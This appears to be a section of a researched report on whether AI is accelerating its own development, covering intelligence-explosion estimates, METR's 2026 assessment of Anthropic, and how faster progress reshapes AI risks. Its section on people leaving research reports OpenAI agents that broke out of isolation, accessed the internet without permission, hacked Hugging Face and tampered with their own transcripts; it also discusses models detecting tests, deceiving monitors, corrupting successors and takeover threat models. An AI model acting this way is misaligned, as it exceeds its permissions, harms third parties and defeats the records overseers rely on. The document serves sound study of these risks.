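### A century in a decade without a loop

Technological progress could also speed up enormously even if AI never entered a self-sustaining loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI can supply grows about 25-fold. Each year, developers can run roughly ten times as many copies on the same chips, and they have about 2.5 times as much computing power. This growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny part of the world's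 research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, it largely determines how fast total research effort grows.

By their estimate, a century of technological progress would fit into a decade if AI research effort grew about 1,000-fold in that time. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop. AI still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running it doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which is 1,000 times the stricter requirement.

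The argument assumes a decade of such efficiency gains, which is a lot when research keeps getting harder and no self-sustaining loop makes up for it. But it could hold with much smaller gains. If computing power doubled every year, an efficiency gain of about 25 per cent a year would meet the stricter requirement. With no efficiency gain, research effort would still grow about 1,000-fold, which is enough only if experiments and equipment cause no extra delay. The argument depends more on computing power, which would have to grow a thousandfold in ten years.

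MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some fields would lag, but argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. They add that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about total progress, but that progress would be uneven. A world with a hundred years of new mathematics and five years of new medicine would face different problems from one in which every field had advanced at the same rate.

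Once AI systems can do almost all the intellectual work of research, their growing numbers are enough to cause the acceleration in this argument. The acceleration doesn't come from AI improving AI, but it does depend on AI reaching that level, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades.

### Four combinations of ability and speed

Level and speed can combine in four ways. "Modest" here means up to about human level.

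| | Slow improvement | Fast improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence would be fatal even if it took decades of ordinary research | Christiano in 2026: AI takes over AI research and may reach superintelligence within months |
| **Modest ability** | Lambert: AI becomes central to its own development, but friction keeps progress close to linear | Hanson: an economy run by uploaded human minds doubles every few months |

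Lambert expects AI to cause "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but his position is mainly about pace. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. Linear progress can still lead to very capable AI, but it takes longer, so AI with modest ability may eventually become highly capable while still improving slowly.

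Modest ability and fast improvement are also unlikely to coexist for long, because fast improvement soon produces high ability unless AI meets a ceiling near human level. Hanson's uploaded minds could work on better minds, and in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, AI research effort soon far exceeds that of all humanity.

People also disagree about how dangerous high ability would be if it arrived slowly. *AGI is not a milestone*, an article in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, uses the distinction between capability and power to reject the idea of a point after which humanity can no longer stay in control. Because the effects of an AI system depend greatly on the environment in which people let it operate, its release does not settle whether it will transform the world.

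This objection is strongest when improvement is slow. If each generation of AI takes several years, people can see what it does, restrict its access and adjust the rules before the next one arrives. If several generations arrive in a year, people would have to make these changes just as quickly, or keep new systems out of use until they had caught up. The danger of a given level of ability can therefore depend on how fast AI reached it.

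### The ability that closes the loop

An AI can be highly intelligent in general without starting a self-amplifying loop, because the loop requires it to be good enough at AI research that its improvements last and outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement depends on self-reference, and that without a certain formal capacity for it, a system's attempts to improve itself degenerate instead of compounding. This may well be true of an AI that rewrites itself without human help, but it is less convincing for a company, where researchers can study a model, diagnose its faults and decide what to change in the next one. The feedback loop could work there even if the AI has little understanding of itself, provided that people supply what it lacks.

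Starting the loop is also easier than keeping it going. Genewein and colleagues think an explosive transition from AGI to superintelligence is most likely if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously "over an extended range of capabilities". An AI might excel at making existing training programs more efficient but be unable to devise a new approach once those gains ran out. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that even if AI gets better at improving AI over a few generations, progress may not keep accelerating.

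The loop also depends on different skills from those that would let AI outsmart people. It requires skill at designing experiments and training models, whereas escaping human overseers would require planning, persuasion and hacking. AI could therefore speed up its own development while still poor at persuasion. How long that would last depends on whether advances in AI research carry over to other abilities, which Liu and colleagues treat as an open question. An AI good enough at research could also work on its own weaknesses, if its developers asked it to or failed to stop it.

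## How strong the loop was by late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at the companies that build it, and progress at one of them had roughly doubled in speed. This is consistent with a self-amplifying loop but doesn't establish one. AI could take over most research tasks and still speed up progress only a little, if the remaining tasks took most of the time. It could also double the pace of progress once and then have no further effect. The evidence is strongest on how much of the work AI does and weakest on whether each gain leads to a bigger one.

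### How much of the research AI does

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

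The code figure leaves out work other than coding, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The 26 per cent figure covers more of the research process, but it doesn't show whether AI did the hardest or the easiest quarter of the work. It also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent.

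Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to infer researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output in all of Kwa's models. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality and concision is strong, because AI makes code so easy to produce that people may accept longer programs, or ask for programs they wouldn't have thought worth writing.

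Tests of individual research skills show how quickly AI became able to take on this work. *Automating AI Research* collects several of them. Its author, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, but most of the tests come from outside the company.

| Test | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
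| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training test | Make the training of a small language model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the training program in the last test four times as fast. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, which measures how well it can improve small language models through further training. The best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent by April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for versions of the same small models that professional researchers had trained.

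The tasks in these tests have clear goals, and a computer can score them. AI did much worse on the problems that held up researchers in practice. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI's best model solved only 8 per cent of a set of research and engineering bottlenecks that the company's staff had run into. Chan and colleagues note that by September GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

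AI's judgement about research is harder to assess. The AI agents that Salvaggio describes persisted with failed approaches, but Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which ideas would work. Both findings can be right, because choosing between two written ideas is easier than noticing mid-project that one's own idea is bad. An automated research workforce would have to do both.

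### How much faster progress became

Even if AI does a lot of the work, people may not get more done. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). METR (2026) believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but its follow-up experiment provides only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it had no reliable way to time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

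People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for 2027. METR asked about value separately from speed because AI encourages people to do more of whatever it does quickly. An engineer who can make a chart in one minute instead of twenty may make ten charts where one would have done, and the company gains little from the extra nine.

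Such estimates may also be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

One way around the problem is to measure how fast the models improve instead of how fast researchers feel they are working, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed employees about fifteen times.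 METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain of this figure and wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

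The estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, in which case the true acceleration was smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

There may instead have been a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change of pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers chance and a one-off rise in training compute among the explanations for an earlier jump in benchmark scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with one large step at Anthropic's Mythos model and little change otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising at the faster pace. Including these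 models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

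People outside Anthropic cannot easily check the 80 per cent figure. The company had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can examine the doubling in some detail but have to take the explanation largely on trust.

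There are some grounds for that trust. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't looking for evidence of something it already believed. Anthropic's own figures were also close to METR's, though the company had described them more cautiously in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning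 threshold.

The finding still covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant but notes that it may not carry over to more complicated real-world work. AI developers train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, so the speed of progress could double on those tasks but increase much less on others.

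### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to account for half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it still contributes half of the old overall pace. For total progress to double, algorithms must contribute one and a half times the old overall pace, so researchers have to improve them three times as fast as before. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

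Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress without more experiments requires nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need even more help to maintain it. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, though it could be much lower or higher. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve times, but METR's doubts about such surveys apply here too.

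Cotra compares this to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. She finds the result alarming because the speed-up should grow if AI continues to improve. But in the same calculation, making researchers about ten times as productive only doubled the rate at which models improved. With the assumptions above, even a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress only about 5.5 times as fast, and the gain would be smaller once the easier discoveries ran out. Whether the loop runs away therefore depends on how quickly AI can provide each further tenfold increase in labour.

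### Whether the gain compounds

The usual approach is to estimate r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop accelerates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues rely on their results. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

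Chan and colleagues calculate how progress would accelerate if the central estimates still held after AI had taken over all the research. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the pace of progress rises with efficiency to the power 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements recently took to double the efficiency of training. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

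The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when some of them duplicate one another's work. If r stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 32 months with a λ of 0.7. The loop would still accelerate in either case, but people would have up to 15 more months to respond.

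The high λ may partly reflect how Ho and Whitfill measured research labour. They counted the people who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also contributed. If their number grew at a different rate, the estimate of r would be wrong too.

Chan and colleagues also discuss why r might be lower or higher than these estimates. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and some algorithms work well only at large scale, so part of the apparent return on research may be a return on chips. If so, r would be lower for a company running the loop on a fixed stock of chips. But r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as giving it better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more ordinary researchers, which may understate its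 value.

The largest uncertainty is whether the computing power used for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If it does, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

METR's assessment provides some new evidence about the strength of the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines what it implies for each step. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour, combined with the available computing power, produces more research effort, which leads to more capable AI.

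Davidson became much more confident that better AI supplies more labour, because only about two years' worth of ordinary model progress had added far more labour than he expected. He changed his mind only slightly about whether computing power limits progress. Anthropic's progress sped up even though the growth of its training compute didn't, which counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps without more chips. But a twofold speed-up can't rule out the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the coming twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

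Davidson also has an argument for people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If extra labour from AI wasn't the reason, then each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than people had thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. Higher returns to effort would make a future loop stronger, so these sceptics have some reason to take the loop more seriously. The argument works only to the extent that the higher returns last. A single lucky discovery in late 2025 would have the same effect on the figures without making the next discovery any easier.

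Davidson regards METR's findings as definite but not overwhelming evidence that progress will accelerate, and concludes that it "could still go either way". In September, Chan and colleagues judged that automation hadn't yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching that level.

### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers were already worried before most of this evidence existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

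The 25 participants are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including people from a training programme in AI safety. People who think the subject is important were probably more likely to accept.

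The participants' disagreements may be more informative than the total. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then moves on to research. They disagreed about what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Company researchers see the most capable systems first, but they also have more reason to believe that their employers' plans will succeed. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that no longer needs people, which is a weaker condition than an r above 1. Participants who agreed that such an explosion is possible therefore didn't necessarily agree that progress would keep accelerating.

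Most published forecasts are about when AI will be able to do all AI research. Early in 2026, Transformer reported that Cotra gave this a 10 per cent chance of happening by the end of the year. OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, but didn't expect it in 2026. He argued that AI research consists mainly of enlarging existing systems, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could automate most of this work without having radically new ideas.

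Forecasts shifted to earlier dates during the autumn. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. If they are harder, the automated share, which has risen from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, could reach 90 per cent quickly and then stay there for a long time.

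Cotra considers a scenario in which the acceleration also compounds, where a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But this depends on both the speed of automation and the strength of the loop, and the evidence about the loop is much weaker than the evidence about automation. Davidson likewise updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

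### How to tell acceleration from a runaway

A further increase in speed wouldn't be enough to show that the loop amplifies itself. Suppose AI does its share of research almost instantly, and that share rises from 50 to 75 to 90 per cent. Research becomes 2, 4 and then 10 times as fast. This acceleration comes entirely from AI taking over more of the tasks, so it stops once AI does all the tasks it can, even though it looks like a runaway on a graph.

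Averages can mislead in a similar way. Todd shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the combined growth rate rose because Anthropic made up more and more of the total. An industry-wide measure of AI progress could rise for the same reason if the fastest developer took the lead.

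Better tests would hold some of these causes fixed.

| What to observe | Ordinary acceleration | Self-amplifying loop |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress after AI's share of the work stops rising | Levels off or falls | Keeps rising |
| The time algorithms take to double in efficiency, with computing power fixed | Stays the same or gets longer | Gets shorter each time |
| How much a new model speeds up work on the next one, with the same staff and chips | The extra gain shrinks with each generation | The extra gain grows with each generation |
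| The effect of many more AI researchers on the same chips | Small, because they wait for experiments | Large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research |

The first test would be the clearest, but its result would come late, when AI was already doing nearly all the research. Companies could carry out the others sooner. A developer could give two similar teams the same computing power but different models, the newest and the previous one, and compare how much each team improved training efficiency. Repeating this with every new model would show whether the advantage was growing. The developer could also vary the computing power to find out how well extra AI labour makes up for running fewer experiments.

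Better estimates of r require information that companies rarely publish. Chan and colleagues want to know how developers divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. They also want regular figures on AI's share of research contributions and the pace of algorithmic improvement. If Anthropic's models were improving four times as fast in late 2027, these figures would help show whether AI had taken over more tasks, the company had bought more chips, or each generation of AI was contributing more to the next.

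## Why speed is feared and how it changes the ranking of risks

New chips, automation and a self-amplifying loop could all make AI progress several times faster. The faster pace might last longer with one than with another, but while it lasted, everyone outside the laboratory would face much the same problems. A tenfold speed-up is a convenient example because, in Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches that pace about a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research.

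Speed does harm mainly because some processes speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if every historical process ran ten times as fast, the same events would happen sooner. But AI research could speed up tenfold while people still thought, argued and learned at their usual rate. Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it.

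### Institutions that keep their own pace

If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of technical change at today's pace, and it might regulate systems that nobody used any more. To keep up, the legislature would have to pass the law in about ten weeks.

Some delays come from fixed rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on it almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance, a requirement that would have delayed a better vaccine just as long.

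People may also make bad decisions when they hurry to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

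Defences can fall behind threats for similar reasons. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus then copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they might keep pace with each other. But even if AI finds and fixes a flaw in an hour, thousands of hospitals and water companies still have to install the fix. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* quotes Anthropic's warning that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

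Physical bottlenecks slow many threats down too. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval take time. AI software could therefore improve ten times as fast while new weapons arrived only slightly sooner. This is reassuring about weapons that need a large industry, such as fleets of drones, but less so about a virus, which a single laboratory has to make only once.

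Institutions can also move faster than they usually do. In 2020 many governments closed schools and borders within weeks. AI could help officials draft rules, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but think the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions. Emergency measures save time partly by skipping consultation, which becomes harder to justify if the emergency lasts for years.

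### People who leave the research process

People are slow, so a developer that wants to go faster has a reason to do without them. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. A researcher who hasn't designed an experiment for two years may not notice that an AI's experiment is misleading.

The AI that replaces these researchers may help to write its successor's training data, grade its answers and test it, so a flaw in one model could affect the next. This could happen by accident. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers have found training data can carry some of one model's unwanted traits into another. An AI with aims of its own might also corrupt its successor on purpose, for example by training it to share those aims. Ord warns that a single such system could corrupt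 all later ones.

A faster loop gives a flaw more chances to spread before anyone finds it. Suppose people need six months to discover a hidden flaw. If the developer replaces its model once a year, at most one successor inherits the flaw in that time. If the developer replaces it every month, about six do, and by then the flawed models may have written many of the tools people would use to look for the flaw.

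An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows part of what could go wrong. The company set about 1,200 of its internal AI agents to work on tests of hacking ability, each isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. People who no longer do the research themselves depend on such records to find out what happened. These agents weren't building a successor, so the incident is not evidence that flaws pass from one generation of AI to the next.

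AI could also speed up oversight and safety research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems produced better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove flaws that make a model perform badly. But a model with a hidden aim may perform very well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour. AI will probably help most with safety problems that have a clear score. Honesty is much harder to score, and Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight.

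### Small leads that become large

Suppose two developers are advancing at today's pace, one six months ahead of the other. The leader automates its research and starts to move ten times as fast, and its rival does the same six months later. During those six months, the leader makes five years' worth of progress and the rival makes half a year's worth, so the gap between their systems grows from six months' worth of progress to five years' worth.

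Chan and colleagues argue that the existing checks on power, within and between countries and companies, work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would overcome all opposition. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines it as enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination".

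A leader that expects to lose such an advantage once its rival catches up has a reason to use it quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way to use it, shutting down every other AI programme by threat or force. Rivals can foresee this, so they have a reason to strike first. They might do so even if the leader never meant to attack, because they can't be sure of its intentions.

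The gap may stay small if the leader's methods spread. At the tenfold pace, a rival that gets them after six months is five years' worth of progress behind, but one that gets them after a month is only ten months' worth behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate leaves out models that companies use only internally. At the tenfold pace, even four months would amount to more than three years' worth of progress. New methods would have to spread ten times as fast for the gap to stay as small as it is today.

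A lead in AI also doesn't translate directly into military power. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. If missiles became unreliable, the country could smuggle nuclear weapons into those cities in advance. Rendall and colleagues answer that countries might still be quick to fire in a crisis if they feared, even mistakenly, that they were losing their deterrent. Nuclear weapons also don't protect a country from a group within it that uses AI to seize power.

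### Larger jumps between systems

If AI progress became ten times faster and a developer still released a new model every six months, each model would be five years' worth of progress ahead of the last at the old pace. GPT-2, released in 2019, was barely coherent. GPT-4, released about four years later, could answer questions fluently and had broader general knowledge than any living person. At ten times the pace, that change would take about five months, so a single release could skip all the intermediate models.

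People learn about dangerous systems partly from the mild failures of weaker ones. Ord thinks larger jumps in capability would remove this opportunity. Researchers can study a system that deceives people clumsily, but if the next one they see already deceives people well, they may never get a clear example.

People also need time to investigate a failure. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 and published its technical report on 26 August. At the tenfold pace, AI would have made at least eight months' worth of progress between the disclosure and the report.

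A developer could keep the jumps in capability small by testing a new model every 18 days instead of every six months. This would help with flaws that show up in quick tests, but some only appear once many people have used a system for a while. It also wouldn't add time, which the French AI safety centre CeSIA sees as the main advantage of a slow takeoff, because people who discover a problem with their safety methods can correct it before AI becomes much more powerful.

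Slow progress doesn't guarantee that people will learn from failures. Rendall and colleagues compare AI with nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to act as if deterrence will never fail. They worry that early success in making AI behave well could cause similar complacency. The loss from skipping intermediate systems therefore depends on how well people would have used the warnings from those systems.

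### How the two accounts rank the risks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, begins his discussion of AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by defining the level of AI he means. His "civilizational concerns" start with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Starting from a level of capability is the threshold account's approach. Amodei's definition also includes millions of copies that work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but that describes how fast the AI thinks, not how fast it improves. Someone who holds the feedback-loop account would first ask how soon an even better system will replace it.

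The two starting points lead to different rankings. In the table, a risk ranks high if the account gives a direct reason to expect it and the harm could be very large or permanent.

| Risk | Threshold account: rank and expected warning | Feedback-loop account: rank and expected warning | Evidence that would move it up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one deceptive system | **Highest.** A system outdoes its overseers at planning, persuasion or hacking | **High.** New systems arrive before people have finished testing the old ones | Up: systems hide their plans from monitors in real use. Down: monitors reliably catch systems that researchers have trained to deceive |
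| Biological and cyber misuse | **High.** AI gives beginners the skills of experts | **High.** Designing an attack takes less time than putting a defence in place | Up: beginners complete dangerous laboratory work with AI's help. Down: vaccines and software fixes reach people much faster |
| Inherited flaws | **Medium.** A flaw appears in a system strong enough to do great damage | **Highest.** The same unexplained behaviour turns up in one model after another | Up: traits survive when developers filter the training data. Down: people can trace and remove them |
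| Concentration of power | **High.** One group alone controls a superhuman system | **High.** A company's internal models pull further ahead of everyone else's | Up: the leader keeps its methods secret for longer. Down: several rivals stay level |
| War between states | **Medium.** A rival nears a level of AI that others consider decisive | **Medium to high.** A rival's progress visibly accelerates | Up: governments treat a rival's AI as grounds for attack. Down: nuclear deterrents stay secure and rivals trust one another's assurances |
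| Job losses | **Medium.** AI does a job as well as a person for less money | **Medium.** Many occupations shrink at the same time | Up: workers who lose their jobs can't find others. Down: employment holds up where AI can already do most of the work |
| Gradual loss of human influence | **Medium.** AI becomes the better choice for most roles in business and government | **Low to medium.** No special warning, because steady progress is enough | Up: governments respond less to voters as they depend less on their work. Down: people keep real authority where AI is cheaper |

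### Risks that rank high on both accounts

Takeover, misuse and concentration of power rank high on both accounts, though not always for the same reasons.

Takeover ranks first among the risks on the threshold account because it requires a system that can outsmart the people in charge of it. Fast improvement makes takeover more likely by leaving less time for tests and repairs. The two accounts would still lead people to react differently to the same news. Suppose that in 2028, as AI progress was slowing, researchers discovered a system that could deceive every monitor they had. On the threshold account, the danger would have greatly increased. On the feedback-loop account, the slowdown would be partly reassuring, because people would have time to build better monitors before a more capable system arrived.

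The threshold for biological misuse is far below superintelligence. AI only has to give someone without the right training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, which it could do while still being worse than people at most other work. Chan and colleagues point out that the order of advances matters too, since AI could become good at biology before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. Cyber misuse depends less on the pace of progress because defenders can use the same AI as attackers, though organisations that are slow to update their systems would still be exposed.

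AI could concentrate power by reducing the number of people needed for a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that conspirators have traditionally had to recruit many others, whereas a small group could let AI systems do much of the work. A company might also gain political power without seeking it, if a government came to depend on its AI for critical operations. People who think of the singularity as a capability threshold would watch for a system that could replace the soldiers and officials a coup requires, while those who think of it as a feedback loop would watch the gap between what a company uses internally and what everyone else can use. Outsiders may not see either sign, because a company can use its best systems for months before releasing them.

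Measures against misuse can make the concentration of power worse. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences first. This kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but gave a few large companies an ability that others lacked. The spread of open models makes it harder for one company or state to dominate, but puts dangerous skills in more hands. Evidence that open models are catching up should therefore lower estimates of the risk of concentration and raise estimates of the risk of misuse.

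### Risks that depend more on the account

The accounts differ most over inherited flaws. On the threshold account, a flaw that passes from one weak model to the next is an ordinary defect that becomes dangerous only when it reaches a system that can do great harm. On the feedback-loop account, the flaw matters much earlier, because people may be unable to remove it by the time such a system exists. Researchers could test how serious this risk is by giving one model a harmless trait, such as an unusual preference, and counting how many generations it lasts. If the trait disappeared after one or two generations of normal training, the risk would rank much lower.

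War ranks lower than its consequences alone would suggest because it is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which a country might attack to secure the benefits of AGI or deny them to a rival. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent another country from gaining one. If they are right, the danger of war may be greatest after the first country has built AGI.

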